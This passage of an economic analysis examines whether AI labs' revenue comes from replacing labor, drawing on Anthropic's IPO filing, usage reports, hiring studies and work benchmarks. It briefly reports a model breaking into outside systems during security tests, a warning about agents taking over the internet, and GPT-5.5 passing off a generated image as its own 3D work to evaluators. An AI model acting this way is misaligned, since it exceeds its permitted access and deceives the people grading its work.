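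Fried quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who puts yearly spending on enterprise software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic had counted that spending instead, its market would have been about a twentieth of the size.

An invented example shows how such a ceiling works. Suppose a country employs 10 million office clerks at $50,000 a year, for a total of $500 billion in wages. If AI models could do 60% of the clerks' work, a lab could claim a market of $300 billion. Now suppose that employers hand over only half of that work, that competition holds the price to a fifth of the wage, and that the lab wins a third of the sales. Its revenue would be $10 billion. All of these numbers could be wrong, but an addressable market leaves out all three reductions. Much of the gap between $300 billion and $10 billion exists because customers keep most of the savings, which is the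 old problem of appropriability.

The $30 trillion figure also doesn't imply that workers will be replaced, because an agent that helps a clerk with 60% of the job would count as much as one that replaces six clerks in ten. The method includes scientific research as long as someone earns a salary for doing it. But it values a biologist's work at the biologist's salary, without counting the value of any resulting drug, so a lab that planned its research by this measure would rank curing a disease below processing insurance claims.

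Companies have claimed larger and larger potential markets. Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by putting a value on every mile people travel by private car and public transport. WeWork claimed $3 trillion in an offering that it later abandoned. In 2026 SpaceX, which is best known for rockets, told investors that its potential market was $28.5 trillion. It attributed $26.5 trillion of that to AI, including $22.7 trillion, or about 80% of the total, to enterprise applications.

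SpaceX and Anthropic arrived at nearly the same total despite having very different businesses. I would be cautious about inferring a research plan from either company's figure. The analysts in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) thought the figure was as much marketing as math. But Anthropic had some choice in how to market itself, and could have told investors to think of it as a very large software company or a future drug company.

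Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett helped found Mechanize, a startup that launched in April 2025. At launch, its founders presented the wages paid to workers as the potential market for automating work, and put them at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

OpenAI's early plans for agents also resembled a pay scale. The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI executives had told some investors about agents costing $2,000 a month for well-paid office workers, $10,000 for software development and $20,000 for PhD-level research. Those prices come to $24,000, $120,000 and $240,000 a year. The research agent was the most expensive, so OpenAI apparently saw science partly as another kind of labor to sell.

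Prices since then have looked much less like salaries. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour to run a managed agent, plus the tokens it uses. The hourly fee would come to about $700 a year for an agent that ran nonstop. The tokens could cost far more, but their price doesn't depend on what a person would earn for the same work.

### Bills that software budgets may not cover

Anthropic's spending commitments will be hard to meet with ordinary software revenue. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031, and $69.8 billion is due within a year of September 2026. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. As Fried points out, many of them pay by use and have made no multi-year commitment, while Anthropic must make minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers.

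The commitments are somewhat less binding than the total suggests. Either side can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings estimated how much revenue Anthropic's investors must be expecting. They started from a valuation of $2 trillion, the top of the expected range. They assumed that investors want a return of 10% a year, that shares will trade at 21.3 times earnings, and that Anthropic will keep 23.7% of its revenue as profit after tax. They concluded that Anthropic would need $519 billion of revenue a year by 2031. Applied to $2 trillion over a full five years, those assumptions seem to give closer to $640 billion, so their estimate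 may be low.

Either figure is more than a third of what Bajarin thinks businesses outside China now spend on enterprise software. Payroll is a much larger budget, and taking over work that companies already pay people to do looks like an easier way to find $500 billion than persuading them to buy much more software. Still, Anthropic could perhaps win that much of the software market, or software spending could grow. I think the computing bills are stronger evidence of a pull toward replacing labor than the $30 trillion, because they are real and somebody has to pay them.

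Bernstein and Cummings doubt that the revenue will arrive. They have argued for some time that AI looks like a bubble, and they calculate that if Anthropic earned half what its valuation implied, shareholders would lose $1 trillion.

For now, investors can pay many of the labs' bills. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised at most about $64 billion. But the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That is more than twice what customers had paid Anthropic in the first nine months of the year.

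Money from shareholders lets the founders pursue research that no customer wants yet, and the founders' voting control makes it hard for shareholders to object. But shareholders bought their shares because they expected large profits. If those profits looked unlikely, Anthropic would find it harder to raise money again, and its employees, many of whom presumably hold shares, would notice too.

### Harms that come back to the company

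Anthropic devoted about 69,800 words of its prospectus to risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with other technology companies' filings. Meta's risk section had 15,600 words, and the longest of the others, at 50,400, came from a quantum computing company. Anthropic's list includes ordinary problems, such as losing key staff, but also people using AI to build deadly weapons and AI systems acting on their own. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The company also disclosed that one of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

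In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, accepts that Anthropic covered catastrophic risk, job displacement, rogue agents and the concentration of power. But he objects that the filing presents each of these harms as something that might cost Anthropic money, and so addresses job losses only in terms of how they could affect shareholders.

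The wording supports him, at least in the passages that Ortutay (2026) quotes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to its reputation and harm to its business. It similarly warned investors that employees, many of whom joined because of its safety mission, might leave if they came to feel it wasn't living up to its values.

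But a risk section is supposed to be about the investment, so a long discussion of unemployment with no link to the business would be out of place there. Anthropic's founders write about the wider world elsewhere. In their letter to shareholders, they describe AI as something people can use for good or ill, and present the company as a way to get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Chakravorti's criticism of the risk section is therefore mostly fair, but it would apply to nearly any company's risk section.

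His claim about what Anthropic left out is better supported. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and no mention of deskilling, in which workers lose an ability because a machine does the task for them. One of his examples is a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm. Such a doctor is unlikely to sue the AI company or even stop using its product. If Anthropic chose its warnings by asking which harms might lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales, it could easily have missed deskilling.

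His other examples are weaker. A fraud algorithm wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, and Kenyan workers had the traumatic job of labeling toxic content, but Anthropic was responsible for neither, so it is unsurprising that its prospectus doesn't discuss them. Job displacement is a partial exception to the pattern, because workers who lose their jobs to Claude aren't Anthropic's customers and mostly have no claim against it. But they can vote, and the risk of political backlash could plausibly lead a company to warn investors about unemployment but not about fading skills.

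Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" on the harms to people other than its investors. Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, and he says that Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than its results. He has an interest in the idea, because he runs a register of AI harms, with 103 entries, that could supply much of the material for the statement. Still, a report written for the people AI affects would be a far better test of which harms a lab takes seriously than a document written for people buying its shares.

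Reviewers disagreed about whether the warnings were too strong or too mild. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to look like a fairly normal company to investors.

They may both be right, since they are comparing the prospectus with different things. It is alarming next to Meta's but mild next to a September 2026 warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. If Anthropic softened its language for investors, that would be a small example of money influencing how a lab talks about risk, but it would not show that money had influenced what the lab's scientists study.

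### Selling work to itself

The November amendment added a warning about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." The company told investors that it might reach this threshold "imminently," based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. According to Rijo, crossing it could trigger extra safety rules.

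This fits Mowshowitz's reading that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI. If he is right, Claude's most important work may never appear in Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic gets paid when a bank uses Claude to write software, but when Anthropic itself uses Claude to run an experiment, the accounts show only a larger computing bill.

The Information reported in November 2026 that the 15 members of Anthropic's custom chip team were using Claude for engineering and design. If this spared Anthropic from hiring more engineers, it is a small example of AI replacing labor without bringing in revenue for it.

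Customers still matter to such a plan because they help pay for the computers Claude uses for the research. A company that fell behind its rivals would lose those customers.

I consider "core business plan" an informed commentator's interpretation. The huge orders for computing are consistent with it, but a company that simply expected many more customers would need them too. Better evidence would be how Anthropic divides its computing between customers and its own research, and whether research keeps its share when customers are waiting. The third quarter would have been a good time to check, because Anthropic was so short of capacity that it paid well above its usual price.

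The plan also gives Anthropic a conflict of interest. If its commercial future depends on automating research, it has a strong reason to cross the threshold it defines as dangerous in its safety framework. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept outside evaluators on its own, but says that other steps to control the pace of frontier AI have to apply to the whole industry. That position may be reasonable for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, but one would also expect it from a company whose business depends on keeping up with them.

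### What labs pay for models to practice

The tasks a lab buys for later stages of training should reveal more about its priorities than the general first stage does. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. That would have been more than a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue.

An environment for office work might imitate a company's email, spreadsheets and customer records. The model might have to find out why two accounts don't match, and a grader checks its answer. Someone has to invent the problem and decide what counts as a good solution, which is difficult without knowing the job.

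Mercor, which began as a hiring platform, pays doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write tasks and the criteria for grading them. When it raised money in October 2025, it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. Its competitor Surge AI reportedly had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, from customers that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

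These purchases are some of the better evidence that the wage bill influences what labs research. A computer can't easily tell whether a contract protects the client or a financial model makes sensible assumptions. If labs chose tasks only for being easy to check, they would have little reason to pay lawyers and bankers to write grading criteria by hand. They seem to be making well-paid work checkable because they want models that can do it.

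Mechanize, by contrast, seems to have started where work is easy to check. Its founders want to automate the whole economy, and they sell environments to labs as a step toward that. They began with software engineering, for which they offered engineers salaries of $500,000. Ease of checking may not be the only reason, since software also has a large wage bill and is what the labs most want to automate.

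Labs don't publish how they divide this spending among occupations. The companies that supply tasks also recruit mathematicians, physicists and biologists. Raw spending could mislead, because an hour of a surgeon's time costs more than a bookkeeper's. A lab that bought the same number of tasks in every occupation would appear to favor the well-paid ones. It would be much more informative to compare the number of tasks for each kind of work with the wages paid for that work and the difficulty of grading it.

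Anthropic's launch of Claude for Legal is one sign of its interest in professional work. The product competes with Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts and used to run much of it on Claude. After the launch, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic was evidently willing to risk some revenue from model sales to legal software companies for a chance to sell to lawyers directly.

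### What venture investors have backed

Investors have backed AI companies that do only science, which suggests that replacing labor is not the only way to make money from AI. The table lists some of the larger sums that specialist AI companies raised in 2025 and early 2026.

| Company | What it works on | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Agents that write software | $400 million, September 2025 |
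| Sierra | Agents for customer service | $350 million, September 2025 |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery | $600 million, March 2025 |
| Periodic Labs | New materials, using automated laboratories | $300 million, September 2025 |
| Lila Sciences | Automated research in biology, chemistry and materials | about $550 million in total by October 2025 |
| Humans& | AI that helps people work together | $480 million, January 2026 |

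The scientific companies raised as much as the ones selling agents to businesses. Isomorphic, which belongs to Google's parent company, grew out of Google DeepMind's work on proteins. A former OpenAI research leader co-founded Periodic. The founders could have raised money for almost any kind of AI company, and they chose to pursue scientific discoveries. OpenAI, by contrast, has closed its own science unit.

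Investors valued Cognition and Sierra at about $10 billion each and Lila at about $1.3 billion, as one would expect if they preferred businesses that already had paying customers. Humans& fits this pattern less well. Its founders, who came from labs including Anthropic and xAI, said they would build AI around collaboration between people, and investors valued the company at $4.48 billion only months after it started. Those investors may have believed in augmentation, or they may have believed in the founders and left questions about the product for later.

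Six companies are too few to show how venture money as a whole divides between labor and science. The labels also come partly from the companies themselves, and they don't reliably show which products replace workers, since a customer service agent can help staff instead of replacing them and an automated laboratory can replace technicians.

The general labs also raise far more money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026, more than 20 times as much as all the companies in the table combined. Someone who invests in Anthropic doesn't have to choose between replacing labor and making discoveries, so the largest labs' funding is poor evidence of which one investors prefer. It does suggest that investors are betting most of their money on general models.

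### Reading a document written to sell shares

Anthropic's lawyers and bankers wanted the prospectus to attract buyers and to protect the company if those buyers later lost money. They therefore had reason to describe a large market and a bright future, but also to include a long list of warnings, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has described in detail. Anthropic warned investors that opponents in court might use its own public statements about AI risk against it.

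A company therefore loses little by issuing a warning. The revenue figures deserve more trust because serious errors in them would be expensive, although the third-quarter results are unaudited.

The $30 trillion market figure is the least reliable guide to what customers will spend. Sacra estimates that by the end of October Anthropic was earning $80 billion a year, less than 0.3% of that. Half of the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. They could spend ten times as much without cutting any jobs if the extra spending made them productive enough. To earn even a tenth of the $30 trillion, Anthropic would need more revenue than the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 had in total last year.

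## Usage and employment data: whether the revenue replaces workers

A company can pay an AI lab for work without anyone losing a job or missing out on one. It is hard to tell how often this happens because labs and labor economists each have only part of the evidence. The labs know which tasks people give their models, but not what happens to those people's jobs. Labor economists have data on jobs and wages but mostly have to guess which tasks AI has taken over.

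### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. For the March 2026 edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations in the Claude app and the API from one week in February. Claude reads anonymized transcripts and answers a fixed set of questions about them. It matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and classifies it as one of five ways of working with the model.

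Two of the five conversation types count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the user also hands over the task but comes back with corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. The other three types count as augmentation: working through a task together, asking Claude to check something, and learning about a subject. These labels describe only the conversation, so a worker whose conversations all count as automation can still have a job.

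The balance in the app has gone back and forth, according to figures that Anthropic (2026) published in *Economic primitives*.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

PPC Land reported that augmentation rose slightly to 53% in February 2026. Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still toward automation and that the August data exaggerated it. With so few data points, it's hard to be confident about any trend.

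In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of conversations in the app. Part of the gap comes from the product itself, because when a program sends Claude a thousand invoices, nobody is there to reply. Nearly half of the API traffic in November 2025 was coding and other computer work, and another 13% was office administration. The shares of sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled over the next three months.

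Automation in the API then fell sharply in February 2026, which seems odd for a company selling agents. PPC Land attributes the fall to how Anthropic classifies the work. Claude Code traffic was growing quickly, and Claude Code splits each coding job into many small calls, which Anthropic labels separately. If that explanation is right, the drop has little to do with how much work people were handing over to Claude.

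The latest edition, from June 2026, adds a 1-to-5 measure of Claude's autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. Anthropic (2026) found that autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. For example, people writing a blog post typically went through 13 rounds with Claude in the chat product but gave it a single prompt in Claude Code.

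Anthropic also found that conversations about work from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. A lab that charges by the token therefore tends to earn more from well-paid work. Users were also more involved in these conversations, which Anthropic reads as a sign that the model is helping workers more than displacing them. This interpretation seems right for the conversations themselves, but a company whose lawyers get more done with Claude may still hire fewer lawyers.

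None of these percentages is a share of revenue. Anthropic counts a request for a recipe as one conversation, but an agent that works through the night might cost thousands of times as much as that request. Personal uses like the recipe request made up 42% of conversations in the app in February. The sample also leaves out customers who reach Claude through cloud marketplaces, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

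Outside economists also criticize measures based on chat logs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) argue that these measures put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. A request to "edit a document", for example, could come from almost anyone. Their nationally representative survey of American workers found that workers in many occupations use AI, but that within most occupations fewer than half do.

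### What people hand to OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published a comparable study of Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with personal accounts, people whose employers pay, and OpenAI's own staff. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The paper describes most use as "delegated production", meaning that people ask Codex to do work more than they ask it for advice.

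Organizations use Codex much more than individuals do. Fewer than 1% of active personal users had used it in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of users at organizations. Those 17.3% generated enough text with Codex to make up 63.3% of all the text that organizations generated with OpenAI's products. At OpenAI itself, Codex produced 99.8% of the text.

The delegated tasks are also getting longer. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of personal Codex users who made at least one request in the month estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The data cover only one in a thousand personal accounts and may not reflect how companies use Codex. The percentages also include people who made only one such request in the month, which falls far short of automating their jobs.

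In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's economic value comes from supporting decisions. They sorted messages into asking for information or advice, getting something done ("doing"), and expressing feelings. According to a summary by United Nations University, "doing" made up 40% of all messages and 56% of messages about work. The 56% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 77%, because the companies ask different questions about different kinds of use.

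Both labs are studying their own customers and want to look useful without seeming to threaten jobs. OpenAI's finance chief was one of the reviewers of the Codex paper. The labs choose which figures to publish, though those figures may well be accurate.

### Why a delegated task is not a replaced worker

Suppose a company's ten analysts spend 40% of their time writing reports, and the company hands all the reports to Claude. It could then do the same work with six analysts, or keep all ten and do two-thirds more of their other work. Anthropic would record the same automated conversations and earn the same revenue in either case.

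The company may also save less time than it expects, because somebody has to check the reports. If checking takes half the time that writing did, the company frees up two analysts instead of four. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

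Augmentation can also replace people. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and suggests that this could broaden their jobs. If a marketer starts using AI to analyze her own sales data, her job broadens, but the data analyst she used to ask may have less to do.

### What companies did with the savings

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the company's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction came from companies growing without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about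 a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% by using an agent to check documents against its rules.

These missing hires still count as labor substitution, but the people affected are hard to find, because a reviewer who was never hired doesn't know which company would have hired her.

*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (发现明日产品的, 2026) reports that nine of the companies had also cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal work. This may be the clearest kind of substitution in the interviews, because the companies had been paying outside suppliers for the work and stopped.

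Other details suggest that AI is not replacing workers. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly helped employees. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them so they could spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. The interviewers also sorted about 100 examples of software built with AI. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 80% automated tasks that people had done by hand, and 20% replaced software that the company already had. In the second group, Anthropic takes revenue from other software companies, and no worker is replaced.

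The economists chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, and all the companies were Anthropic customers. Managers also have reason to credit AI for a hiring freeze, since that sounds better than blaming weak sales. The two-thirds figure suggests that reduced hiring is common among keen users of AI, but it doesn't measure how common it is elsewhere.

### More code is not the same as more software

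The labs' agents do the most work in programming, so any large effect on staffing should appear there early. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic produced more code per person as agents spread through the company, and that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

Following the same people over time is better than comparing company averages, which could rise just because Anthropic hired faster programmers. But an employee who adopts a tool might write more code because a busy project began at the same time, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software.

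Johnston and colleagues cite Demirer and colleagues (2026), who found that large gains on individual tasks may carry over only partly to final output, because the human work that follows remains a bottleneck. In software, somebody still has to review the code, test the product with users and persuade people to want it. Johnston and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025) that gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but the experiment found limited evidence that the amount or mix of their tasks changed. A coding agent might well have a larger effect than this office assistant.

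Measuring AI's effect by the amount of code written can greatly overstate how many programmers it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lets programmers write twice as much code but finish only 25% more useful software. A company that wanted no more software than before would still need 80% of its programmers, although an estimate based on code alone would be half. Most companies probably want more software when it gets cheaper, which would keep more programmers employed. The lab charges for the tokens used to write code whether or not anyone releases the result, so some of its revenue comes from code that no customer would have paid a person to write.

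### Customer service and offshore contractors

Customer service tasks, such as dealing with payment and billing problems, are common in the API traffic that Anthropic samples. Anthropic thinks customer service representatives' jobs may be more likely to change because Claude does a high share of their tasks in automated workflows.

The first workers affected may live in other countries. Some companies in Anthropic's interviews cut back on contractors, particularly offshore ones, according to Faisal, and the researchers see this as a possible early warning for the international business services industry. If an American company ends a contract with a call center in Manila, it doesn't lay off anyone at home, so the change wouldn't show up in American employment data.

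Even a clear fall in call center employment wouldn't prove that AI caused it. Self-service websites and ordinary phone menus were reducing calls before chatbots could do much, and companies have long moved this work between countries. A country that receives this work could gain jobs even while AI reduced the worldwide total.

### The dispute over entry-level hiring

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment is about young workers. A Stanford University study from August 2025 found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to that of other workers since companies began adopting it widely, as Fortune (2025) reported. This relative decline could have occurred because exposed jobs disappeared, or because they held steady while other jobs grew.

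AI could plausibly replace young workers first. Companies give beginners well-defined tasks, which are the easiest to delegate to a model, and it's simpler not to hire someone than to fire them. But technology companies hired very heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Both would tend to reduce junior hiring in software even without AI.

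In a March 2026 working paper, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used records of how people use Claude to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but they did find tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations. The hiring evidence needs some care because, as TechInformed notes, Anthropic had to correct a chart of how often people started new jobs after swapping the labels of the most exposed and unexposed groups.

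These findings can be reconciled. A graduate who can't find a first programming job may stay at university or work in a shop, and neither would raise the unemployment rate among programmers. Job advertisements also fit the idea that AI's effect on employment depends on how it is used. Johnston and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that employers wanted fewer people in jobs prone to automation, and more people with more complex skills in jobs where humans work with AI.

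Anthropic has also examined its own hiring. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, its agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, reports that nearly 30% of new technical hires were entry-level before March 2025, compared with 9% since. Anthropic attributes the fall to AI. Outside researchers questioned the company's motives because it was about to sell shares and the report was a good advertisement for its agents.

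The falling share of beginners among Anthropic's technical hires also doesn't mean that it hired fewer of them. A hypothetical company that hired 200 technical staff one year and 700 the next could go from 30% beginners to 9% and still hire slightly more of them, 63 instead of 60. Anthropic was growing very fast, and fast-growing young companies often prefer experienced people. The falling share shows that Anthropic's preferences changed, but not how many beginners it would have hired without Claude.

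### Labor's share of income

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of national income that goes to employees should fall. Output per hour should also rise quickly, because companies would be producing as much with fewer people. If employees' share fell without faster growth in output per hour, that would suggest some other cause.

Several other things could lower labor's share. It was declining long before chatbots, and economists have blamed cheap imports, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. The AI boom can also lower it without replacing anyone, because chipmakers earn large profits with few employees. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation of equipment, so filling data centers with chips that soon become obsolete lowers labor's share even if nobody's pay changes.

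Even with OpenAI and others included, the labs' revenue is still small relative to the whole economy, so AI is unlikely to have changed labor's share of income much so far by replacing workers. Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter would be only about 0.2% of US income even if every customer had been American. Each dollar of revenue could replace more than a dollar of wages, since an agent costs less than a person. But to lower labor's share by one percentage point, all of that revenue would have had to come from replacing American workers at about a fifth of their pay.

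### How much of the revenue replaces labor

Very little of the labs' revenue seems to come from replacing people who then lost their jobs. A much larger part probably comes from work that companies would otherwise have hired or contracted someone to do. Reduced hiring at two-thirds of the companies Anthropic interviewed, cuts to outsourcing, and heavily automated business traffic all suggest this. A substantial part of business revenue can fairly be called labor-substitution revenue, but there are no good grounds for saying that most of it is. The 77% automation figure doesn't estimate this share, because it counts uses rather than dollars.

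Settling whether a lab's revenue replaces workers would require knowing its labor-substitution share, which is the share of revenue that customers would otherwise have spent on employees or contractors. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $1 million a year. It spends $300,000 of that on customer service that contractors used to provide, $200,000 on replacing a software subscription, and $500,000 on programs it would never have paid anyone to write. The labor-substitution share is 30%, even if Claude did all the work without human help.

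Anthropic could estimate fairly cheaply how much of its revenue comes from replacing workers. It already links survey answers to usage, for about 9,700 people in the June edition of the Index. It could also ask business customers what they would have done without Claude, then weight the answers by what each customer pays. Customers might guess wrong, so a better test would be to give a discount to randomly chosen companies and compare their later spending on staff and contractors with that of similar companies that didn't get one. The closest figure Anthropic has published is that 27% of people in its survey said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. That is a share of people rather than of revenue, the respondents were mostly men and disproportionately programmers and managers, and some of the services may have been software rather than work done by people.

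## Benchmarks and research results: which abilities the labs push

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Labs use benchmarks to advertise a new model and to decide what the next one should do better, so their choice of tests gives some idea of which abilities they want. If revenue from replacing labor steers their research, they should put increasing weight on work that employers spend a lot on, even when that work is hard to grade.

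### A test built on the wage bill

OpenAI chose the tasks in its benchmark GDPval largely by what employers pay for them. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the five or so occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Together, workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

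Total wages depend on how many people do a job, so this method favors large occupations over small ones whose results may be worth more. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, adds tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including bioinformatics scientists and environmental scientists.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a five-piece touring band, showing where every microphone and monitor goes. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and two experts agree only 71% of the time.

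In 2025, experts grading OpenAI's GDPval test rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI published this result even though the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by its rival Anthropic. It also paid for extensive expert grading, which it could have avoided by choosing tasks that a computer can check. This suggests that OpenAI is interested in well-paid work itself. But it may have wanted only to measure that work, since a lab can measure an ability without training for it. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a way to see AI's economic effects before they arrive.

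The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of GDPval, in which models compete with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 led the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard in late November 2026 with 1866 points, effectively tied with Meta's Muse Wonder Full and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The firm fixes one of DeepSeek's models at 1600, and by the usual formula for such ratings, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The rating doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 would beat a human professional.

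In September, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. OpenAI also left GDPval out of the score tables it published with Astra. If the wage bill were OpenAI's main guide, releasing a flagship that did worse on a test built from the wage bill would be odd. But Astra improved on other tests of office work, and OpenAI may have decided that using fewer turns justified the lower score.

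### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of paid work, and no frontier lab designed it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers, mostly on the hiring platform Upwork, and kept 240 projects. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

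In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver a 3D model and realistic images in two colors of gold. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

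The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rate had reached 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Labs have released stronger models since then.

Some of the increase probably came from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project, while the later runs allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The testers also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

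The projects cover architecture, animation, audio and many other fields besides programming, so the rise is some evidence that models are getting better at work far from programming, the labs' best market. It can't show whether the labs trained models for that work or whether the ability was a side effect of other training.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the substitution. This kind of work is difficult to train for partly because a lab that used such a judge in reinforcement learning would reward its AI model for work that clients would reject.

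Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on either benchmark would not mean a model could replace a worker, because the tasks are too self-contained. GDPval gives the model all the background it needs, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client.

### Programming dominates the tests

Few benchmarks follow wages as closely as GDPval does. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with a total of 72,342 tasks. They had a language model match each of about 10,000 sampled tasks to occupations in O\*NET. People who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

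The great majority of the tasks are in computing and mathematics, and most involve programming. By the study's count, that field has only 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. Although programmers are well paid, Wang and colleagues also found a large mismatch between the benchmarks and wages, above all for management.

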